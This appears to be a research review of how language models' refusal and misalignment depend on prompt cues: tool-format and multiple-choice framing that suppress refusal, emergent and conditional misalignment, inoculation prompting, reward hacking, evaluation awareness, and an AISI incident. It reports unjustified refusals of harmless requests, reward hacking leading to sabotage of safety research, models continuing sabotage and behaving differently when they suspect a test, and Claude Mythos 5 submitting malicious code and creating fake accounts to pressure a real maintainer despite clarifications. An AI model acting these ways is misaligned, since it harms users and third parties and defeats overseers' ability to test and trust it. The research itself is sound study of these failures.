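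Tool descriptions are normally written in JSON, a structured format with brackets, field names and data types. When the researchers rewrote the same information as plain text, the AUROC recovered to 0.885. When they kept the JSON structure but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, it reached only 0.776. The format therefore mattered more than the content, and the results were similar in two other models. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use leads models to associate this format with taking action.

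They also tested whether the format influences behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the average change in activations that the format caused on harmful requests, then subtracted it while the model replied to prompts with tools. When they subtracted it at moderate strength, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, most of the output was unusable.

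Pan and colleagues applied this result by having the agent's own model judge whether a request was safe before the agent acted. With the tools described in plain text, this check raised the average refusal rate on harmful AgentHarm requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models. With the tools in their usual format, it raised the rate only to 45.0%.

### From recognising harm to refusing

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether models refuse less with tools because they no longer recognise harm. They computed one harm direction from chat and another from tool use, then applied each in the other setting. The chat direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913 when the models had tools, and the tool direction scored 0.732 to 0.941 in chat. The models therefore still encode information about harm when the setting changes, although the chat direction usually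 works somewhat less well with tools.

The two directions differ considerably. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.22 to 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for two directions from the same setting. Transfer can still succeed because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, so even 0.22 can reflect enough shared information to rank most requests correctly.

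The researchers then compared requests with the same harm reading, which is how far the activation lies along a harm direction. With tools, the models mostly complied below a certain reading and refused above it, while in chat they refused at almost every reading. The refusal threshold, the reading at which a model refuses half the time, was higher with tools than in chat for all eight models. For five of them, the chat threshold was below the readings of all the harmful requests.

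The gap in refusal rates between the two settings was therefore largest for the third of requests that the models assessed as least harmful, at 43 to 98 percentage points. It was smaller for the third they assessed as most harmful, though it shrank least in Llama-3.1-8B.

A low threshold in chat would also help explain why the models refused so many harmless requests there. With a low threshold, a model can score nearly perfectly on a chat test, but the score doesn't show how close each request is to the threshold. Suppose a model refuses requests with a reading above 1 in chat and above 4 with tools. It would refuse requests with readings of 2, 3, 5 and 6 in chat, but only the last two with tools.

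### Partially distinct neurons

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether the same neurons contribute to the harm reading in chat and in tool use. For each neuron in four late layers, they calculated how much more it added to the harm reading on harmful requests than on harmless ones. In the seven dense models, which send every token through all their neurons, these differences had a correlation of at least 0.96 between two halves of the requests in the same setting. The correlation between chat and tool use was only 0.11 to 0.45.

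The ablation test worked as follows:

1. Select the neurons that contribute much more with tools than in chat, and a second set for which the reverse is true.
2. Select a third set at random from neurons with similar overall contributions.
3. On new harmful requests, set one group of neurons to its average activity on harmless requests and measure how much the harm reading falls.
4. Repeat this for every group in both settings.

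In all seven dense models, with sets of at least 800 neurons, ablating a setting's own neurons had a larger average effect in that setting than ablating the other setting's neurons or the random set. If both settings used the same neurons equally, ablating either setting's neurons should have the same effect.

The researchers call the contributions "partially distinct" because each setting depends more on some neurons than the other does, though the two don't use separate systems. The test doesn't measure how much the two settings share, since it selects the neurons that differ most. With 8,000 neurons, the pattern held in both settings for 50% of requests in Qwen3-8B and 89% in Llama-3.1-70B.

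The same experiment with attention heads gave no consistent separation. In 8 of 28 comparisons, ablating the other setting's heads had the larger effect. The neuron result also didn't carry over to gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. All these tests measured the harm reading, so the experiment shows that partly different neurons produce that reading but doesn't show that the decision to refuse depends on different neurons.

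### Refusal and multiple-choice questions

Features of a prompt other than tools can also suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They rewrote the questions to work without the answer options and gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

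The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version of a question, even when they usually refused the open-ended version. Their multiple-choice answers to these questions were about as accurate as their answers to questions they never refused, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals.

The instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the answer options themselves, suppressed Llama's refusals on multiple-choice questions. On the open questions, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies, so the researchers used the probability that a reply would begin with "I" to measure refusal. On multiple-choice questions whose open versions Llama usually refused, this probability was about 0.5 without the instruction and 0.05 with it.

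The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. On open-ended questions, the refusal signal built up gradually across Llama's layers. On multiple-choice questions, the model selected an answer letter in layers 15 to 18, and the refusal signal never formed. Activations on these multiple-choice questions were about as close to the refusal direction as activations on harmless questions.

To test whether choosing a letter was blocking refusal, Epifantsev and colleagues ablated ten attention heads that promoted the answer letters. The probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. This suggests some competition between choosing a letter and refusing, but 0.05 is still far below the 0.5 that the model reached without the instruction. In Qwen3-8B, refusal did not return.

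WMDP scores are still evidence of what a model knows, which is what the benchmark aims to measure. But a model that scores high without refusing any questions may still have safeguards that stop it from sharing this knowledge in conversation, so evaluators who want to measure refusal also need to ask open-ended questions.

### Refusal in other languages

Refusal holds up better when the language changes than when the format changes. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that a direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages, and that directions from German, Chinese and Thai work across languages too. These results would be hard to explain if each language had its own refusal mechanism.

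*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports limits to this result in Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. But directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect, even on prompts in the same language.

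The model's activations also separated harmful from harmless requests poorly in Bashkir and Tajik. In these languages, the model seems to have much of its refusal mechanism available but to rarely form the harm signal that would trigger it. When the model uses tools, the harm signal is largely present, but the model more often complies anyway.

### A second mechanism or a shifted threshold

If chat and tool use share one refusal mechanism, tools could reduce refusals by either weakening its harm signal or raising its threshold. Lowering the signal by 3 on every input has the same effect on refusals as raising the threshold by 3. Refusals should return if the signal is restored to its chat level, or raised above that level if the threshold has risen.

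Gupta and colleagues came close to testing this. They compared matched requests with and without tools, and found that 10% to 52% of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Activation along the chat refusal direction was lower with tools in four of the five models, and in all five, lower activation predicted an unsafe call (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). They then set the activation along this direction to its chat value.

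This prevented 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma-3-27B, but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. In most of the prevented cases, the model called no tool at all, and at least 80% of the calls that remained were unsafe. The direction therefore affects whether a model calls a tool more than it affects whether the call is safe.

The explanation may differ between models. A weakened signal fits Gemma-3-27B well, since its chat and tool directions also had a similarity of 0.80. Llama-3.1-70B is a better candidate for a second mechanism. Its two directions had a similarity of only 0.21, its signal hardly fell with tools, and restoring the signal prevented just 13% of unsafe calls. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similarly low value, 0.26, for the same model's harm directions. The evidence for Llama still isn't conclusive, because restoring one direction at one layer may miss other parts of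 a shared signal.

Some replies both refuse and comply, which is also hard to explain as a single decision to do one or the other. Cartagena and Teixeira found that when the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 79.3% of the replies in which it refused in words, compared with 7.2% for Claude. When a reply contained both, the process that produced the written refusal did not control the tool call.

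Overall, the evidence suggests that models use largely the same ability to recognise harm in conversation and in tool use, but get from recognition to refusal differently when tools are present. Whether that different step counts as a second mechanism depends partly on how finely one divides the computation, as it does with circuits.

The distinction affects what an evaluator can conclude from a chat test. If tools only shift a threshold, chat refusals are evidence that the model recognises the harm, and a modest number of tests with tools could locate the new threshold. These tests should include mildly harmful requests, which the shift affects most. The evaluator would have to repeat them for each model because the shift varies so much in size. If the model uses a second mechanism with tools, its chat refusals are weak evidence of how that mechanism behaves, and the evaluator needs a full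 set of tests with tools.

In both cases, the tests should include ordinary conversations in which tools are available but the user doesn't ask for them. Refusal had already fallen in that condition in all eight models, and a chat test without tools would miss the drop.

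## Misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt carries certain cues

Training can tie a model's behaviour to prompt features that the developers never noticed, just as it may lead models to associate the format of tool descriptions with taking action.

### Behaviour tied to incidental features

After a model learns to predict text, developers post-train it to act as an assistant. They usually combine datasets from separate sources, such as one for coding and another for refusals, each with its own style. If most prompts with a certain feature come from one dataset, the model can use that feature as a shortcut for deciding how to respond. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this problem "chunky post-training" in their paper *Chunky Post-Training*.

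They studied it in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data. One of its datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about an invention that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the correct reply rejects the premise. The trained model also rejected true premises in this format, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

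Murray and colleagues tested whether these examples were the cause by training models with different numbers of them. Models trained on fewer false-premise examples denied true facts less often. Adding questions with true premises and correct answers also reduced false denials. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false premises, as intended. Leaving out the rest of the push-back dataset also lowered the rate of false denials, which suggests that datasets can interact. These experiments didn't include the full reinforcement learning stage that normally follows.

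Incidental features of a prompt can also change how a model works out an answer. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use a Python algebra package that the finished model can't run. When researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often, made up the package's output and got more answers wrong.

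In another test, they restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for short answers. The model's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The same change barely affected Qwen2-7B, which had different training data. These are among the few cases where outputs alone are good evidence that a model changed its method, because the steps it writes out become part of the input for its final answer.

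### SURF and TURF

Murray and colleagues found many of these failures with a tool called SURF, which needs access only to a model's outputs. It starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour and a large list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian", taken from Tülu 3's training prompts. It then works as follows:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them. Do this about 360 times.
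2. Give the prompts to the model under test, and have another model score each reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far.
4. Weight each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and use these weights to draw attributes for the next round.
5. Repeat until the scores stop rising, usually after 5 to 15 rounds.

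For example, an attribute shared by two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 60 has a weight of 150. The next round draws it five times as often as an attribute whose only kept prompt scored 30.

SURF found strange replies in several commercial models from 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

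When the researchers searched for unjustified refusals, all 75 final prompts elicited them from four of the six commercial models, but only 1% did from Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the search finds failures, not how common failures are in ordinary use. In most of the searches the researchers checked, reworded prompts still caused failures tens of percent of the time, so the failures didn't depend only on exact wording.

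A second tool, TURF, looks for the source of a failure in the training data:

1. In advance, a language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every training response. TURF groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters.
2. Given a bad reply, it picks out the attributes that make the reply bad, such as containing unnecessary code.
3. It retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes from the training data.
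4. It counts which prompt clusters occur most often alongside them. The likely trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

Tülu 3 sometimes answered questions about language with code when the questions used formal vocabulary. TURF matched formal vocabulary to 831 of the 1,000 retrieved examples. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. A match like this is only a correlation, and confirming a causal link requires retraining the model, as with the false inventions. TURF also requires the training data, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

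### Emergent and conditional misalignment

A similar association can hide more serious misbehaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on a small dataset of programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader bad behaviour, it is called emergent misalignment.

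In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed remedies: mixing the bad data with benign data, training on benign data afterwards, and changing the training prompts to request the bad behaviour. All three greatly reduced misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But misaligned answers often returned when the researchers added cues from the training data.

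In the first experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only those for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. On three versions of the questions with a marine theme, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time, with the highest rate when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on a separate truthfulness test was the same as before training, so that test did not reveal the problem either.

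The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers under this prompt was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. On the standard questions, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix up to 90%.

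The researchers drew 100 answers to each question from each of at least three trained models, so chance in sampling can't explain the low rates of misbehaviour on the standard questions. Like the 3,000 clean tests in the example, the standard questions didn't include the cues that trigger the misbehaviour.

Training on benign data afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 benign examples, models that had first learned from insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the standard rate. That is still only about ten answers out of 2,400, so the benign training had removed nearly all of the misalignment that this cue could reveal, though other cues might reveal more.

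Misalignment can depend on a cue even when no benign data is mixed into the fine-tuning set. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models only on bad medical advice, and every prompt included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with this instruction and at most 1.0% of the time without it. Qwen2.5-14B still gave misaligned answers at least 10% of the time when the instruction was reworded, so it wasn't responding only to the exact words. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where the same model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time with the instruction and 16% without it.

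### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour or presents it as acceptable. Developers then leave the instruction out when they use the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains the idea with a formula. Apart from constants, the pressure on a model to make a response y more likely is

log q(y) − log p(y | prompt)

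Here q(y) is the probability of response y that the training signal favours, and p is the probability the model already gives y. Suppose the training signal favours a bad response 80% of the time. If the model gives that response 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt, training has to make it 80 times as likely. If the model gives it 40% of the time when the prompt asks for it, training only has to double that. Because the prompt accounts for most of the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

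But if the model does change, it learns that change with the instruction present. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The fine-tuned model behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers under some harmless ones, such as one describing it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts didn't have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

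In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all to prompts with a distinctive formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt included that instruction. The researchers then inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this almost eliminated the persona when there was no system prompt, but with the inoculation prompt, those nine claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models. The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the system prompt's wording was very similar to it.

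The side effect was milder with on-policy training, in which models train on responses they wrote themselves. The bad behaviour in this experiment was giving obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. The formula may explain why on-policy training helps, since a model already gives its own responses a fairly high probability under the prompt that produced them. After on-policy training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's responses. It gave none under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced DeepSeek's rate under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%.

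O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine bad behaviour to a cue that ordinary prompts would never contain. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing an invented token that marks a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without this preparation. But prompts similar to those in training still increased misalignment when the token was absent. The method also didn't work reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and ordinary inoculation prompting did as well or better overall.

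### After reward hacking

The fine-tuning experiments use small datasets designed to cause misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

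The Anthropic team then gave the models safety training on chat-style prompts. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-style evaluations, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic evaluations, in which the model carries out tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment. The chat evaluations resembled the safety training, so they measured its effect where it was likely to be strongest.

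Inoculation prompting worked better during reinforcement learning, where it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning was on-policy and included written reasoning, both of which reduced the side effects in their experiments. The evaluations omitted the inoculation prompt, so these figures don't show how the models would behave if a similar prompt appeared in use.

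In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model became more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, models that cheated behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in another replication, so the benefit may depend on the model or training setup.

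Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards, the model endorsed this view in interviews and defended it in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's stated views therefore did not reliably predict how later training would affect it.

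### Internal evidence for conditional personas

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned "conditional personas", or different characters that appear in response to different cues. This is an interpretation of the models' outputs, since they didn't examine activations. The bad behaviour under a cue is broad and covers topics that never came up in training, which would be surprising if the model had only memorised bad responses to particular prompts. But we can't tell from the outputs whether a cue switches on a separate mechanism or strengthens a signal that is always present.

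Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to respond maliciously when a trigger phrase was present and normally when it wasn't. The model's activation along a direction for evil character stayed near its usual level without the trigger and rose sharply with it. The more it rose, the more malicious the response was. However, the researchers deliberately trained in the trigger and measured only a correlation.

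Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for an internal explanation of why some prompts undo inoculation. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models with the malicious-assistant prompt while training them on several kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For a range of other system prompts, they compared the activation just before the reply with the average activation on the inoculated training examples.

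The more similar the activations were, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter ones. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted misalignment less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for similarity of activations and slightly negative for similarity of text.

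This helps explain why a prompt that looks harmless can act as a cue, since the model may represent it much as it represents the training context. The gradual relationship also fits a single signal that different cues strengthen by different amounts, like the harm signal that triggers refusal once it passes a threshold. But the model could still be switching between two mechanisms, because an average over many answers can rise smoothly even if each answer comes from only one of them.

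*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest causal evidence. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same text after describing the speaker as reckless and again after describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of persona directions that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

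However, when Nadaf removed these directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The remaining misalignment may depend on other parts of the model, or the intervention may have been too weak. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so the experiment didn't separate broad misalignment from that narrow behaviour.

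Nadaf also tried editing the weights after training to remove the directions. Under a prompt like those used for inoculation, the edited model again assigned more probability to prewritten misaligned answers. A better test of conditional personas would remove the directions from a conditionally misaligned model while the cue is present. If the misalignment disappeared, the cue would be acting through the same persona signal that produces ordinary emergent misalignment. If it remained, a separate mechanism would be more likely.

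### Good data in the wrong context

Training on data that contains nothing wrong can also cause misalignment in a particular context. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate, such as preserving research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models about situations involving private information, such as a mobile app's user data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. In a similar experiment, training on selecting farm animals by sex made the models more likely to discriminate between men and women, and the share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

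The researchers call this context confusion. They designed the test questions to resemble the training prompts, which probably made the effect larger. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. They also found a smaller effect with selected examples from Dolly, an existing training dataset.

Unlike emergent misalignment, the effect mostly stayed within the related topic, and general alignment tests showed little change. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data didn't reliably reduce the effect. Adding 50 good answers about privacy returned the misalignment rate on privacy questions to about its original level. To use this fix, a developer would need to know that privacy was the affected topic.

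The internal evidence also differs from that for emergent misalignment. The directions for misaligned answers in the three topics were nearly at right angles, so the models hadn't learned one general direction for bad behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the models represented the training prompts and the related test questions similarly, and fine-tuning changed both representations in similar ways. Adding the average change in activations on the training prompts to the original models' activations on the test questions made misaligned answers more common.

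They also intervened during fine-tuning to make the representations of the training prompts less like those of the test questions. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases, although the models also fitted the training data less closely. The results suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model a mechanism for a suitable response, which the model then uses where that response is harmful. A transfer test could therefore succeed here, which would indicate that the model is using the mechanism in the harmful context.

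## When the model recognises a test

Signs of testing can act as a cue, like the fish recipes and coding templates that bring out conditional misalignment. An evaluator can include an ordinary cue in some prompts, leave it out of others and compare the results. Signs of testing are harder to leave out because every prompt an evaluator writes is part of a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The model may mention this in its written reasoning or only represent it in its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not have been reliable.

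### Three conditions

Evaluation awareness makes a test misleading only if three conditions hold:

1. The model detects the test.
2. Detecting it changes what the model does.
3. The signs it detects are absent from deployment, or rarer there.

A short formula shows why all three are necessary. Suppose a model suspects a test on a fraction t of test inputs and a fraction d of deployment inputs. It misbehaves at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it doesn't. If a and b are the same in both settings, then

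deployment rate − test rate = (t − d)(b − a)

For example, suppose the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 90% of test inputs and 10% of deployment inputs, it misbehaves on 0.2% of test inputs and 1.8% of deployment inputs. Running ten times as many tests would only make the estimate of the 0.2% rate more precise.

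If the model recognised every test, the evaluator would see no misbehaviour. Running far more tests wouldn't reveal any, unlike in the example of 3,000 clean tests.

The gap is zero if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test (a = b), or if it is equally suspicious in both settings (t = d). The gap can also be negative, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may take actions it would avoid if it thought they were real. The test then overstates the risk. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately measures the model's suspicion that its environment is simulated, which could make misbehaviour more common, and its suspicion that someone is testing its alignment, which could make misbehaviour less common.

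### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes a model suspect that it is being tested. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested whether a model would sabotage safety research while working as a coding agent inside an AI company. They used four 2025 models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 from before its release. Newer models have since replaced these.

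The tests ran in Petri, a tool in which a second language model plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls. Because Petri's conversations can look unrealistic, the researchers copied the tools and prompt structure of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A model might suspect a test because the task is unusually sensitive, or because something in the environment looks fake, such as a tool result. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues compared three sets of transcripts:

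| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The same tasks, rerun in the simulation | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Sensitive | Simulated |

The first two sets differ mainly in the environment, and the last two in the task. When the researchers showed models one transcript from each of the first two sets and asked which was more likely to be a test, accuracy was close to chance, and the best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could tell the sabotage tests from real use, and often cited the high stakes. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, and most of the remaining suspicion came from the task.

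All the real transcripts in this comparison came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts that it had produced itself. Differences in style between models could therefore have made the judgement easier or harder. The comparison did not include GPT-5.

Suspicion caused by the task weakens the inference less if the same task also causes it in deployment. Suppose a model wonders whether it is in a test when someone asks it to make another model less likely to report wrongdoing. If it wonders this equally often when the request comes from a real researcher, t and d are equal for such requests, and the test still indicates how the model will handle them. A fake-looking tool result, however, raises suspicion mainly in tests, because real tools rarely produce one.

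This argument requires the evaluator to know how suspicious the model is in deployment. This suspicion is hard to measure for the most sensitive tasks because companies probably don't give many of them to models yet. A deployed agent may also see evidence that a simulation can't easily supply, such as months of consistent project history, and become less suspicious than it was in the test.

None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

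These averages include conversations that the model running the test later abandoned. When the tested model showed suspicion, the model running the test could rewind the conversation and try a different approach. The final versions contained less suspicion partly because this procedure selected for conversations where none was visible. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

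In a follow-up with newer Claude models, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. It also tested whether the models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Three of the models therefore sometimes continued sabotage, even though none had been found to start it unprompted.

### What models represent and what they state

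Counting how often a model mentions a test misses any recognition it doesn't put into words. Heidari and colleagues compared internal and stated awareness in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the direction could separate real users' chats from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

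At its best layer, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but at some other layers it did worse than chance. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so some of this separation may come from those differences instead of from whether the model is being tested.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model scored 3,000 replies from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changed its answer because of the test). At least 93.9% of every model's replies scored 0. The internal reading on a prompt also did little to predict whether the model would voice suspicion. Their rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. With so few replies scoring above 0, a strong correlation would have been hard to detect.

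The team could follow this through training in the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released versions from several stages. These are the percentages of replies with any sign of stated awareness:

| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After fine-tuning on example responses | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After training on preferences | 2.5 | 3.8 |
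| After training to reason | 3.2 | 6.1 |

The direction already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models. It changed during the first stage of post-training and then stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later versions. Yet stated awareness in the 32B model rose from 3.4% to 6.1% over those later stages. A model's outputs can therefore mention tests more often without a matching change in this direction.

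Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models by adding the direction to their activations. Pushing towards the "evaluator" side raised the average awareness score by up to 0.7 points in the final Olmo 7B model and 0.2 in the final 32B model. The effect grew with each training stage, although the direction barely changed after the first stage. So adding the direction can make a model talk about being tested, even though the direction's value on a prompt without steering is a poor predictor of whether the model will do so.

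These experiments measured only what the model said about tests, not whether steering made it less honest or more willing to cause harm. The results are therefore evidence about the first condition, detection, but not about the second.

### The replay of the July 2026 incident

An incident during an AISI test let researchers study a model's beliefs about its situation alongside its actions. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the challenge that affected real people and organisations.

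UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst of them. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

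This suggests that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed nobody real would be affected. Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation as follows:

1. Take the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, from the point just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. Add up to 16 clarifications to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real.
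3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tool results and no internet access.
4. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask it directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications about who would be harmed, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it did not attack any less. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

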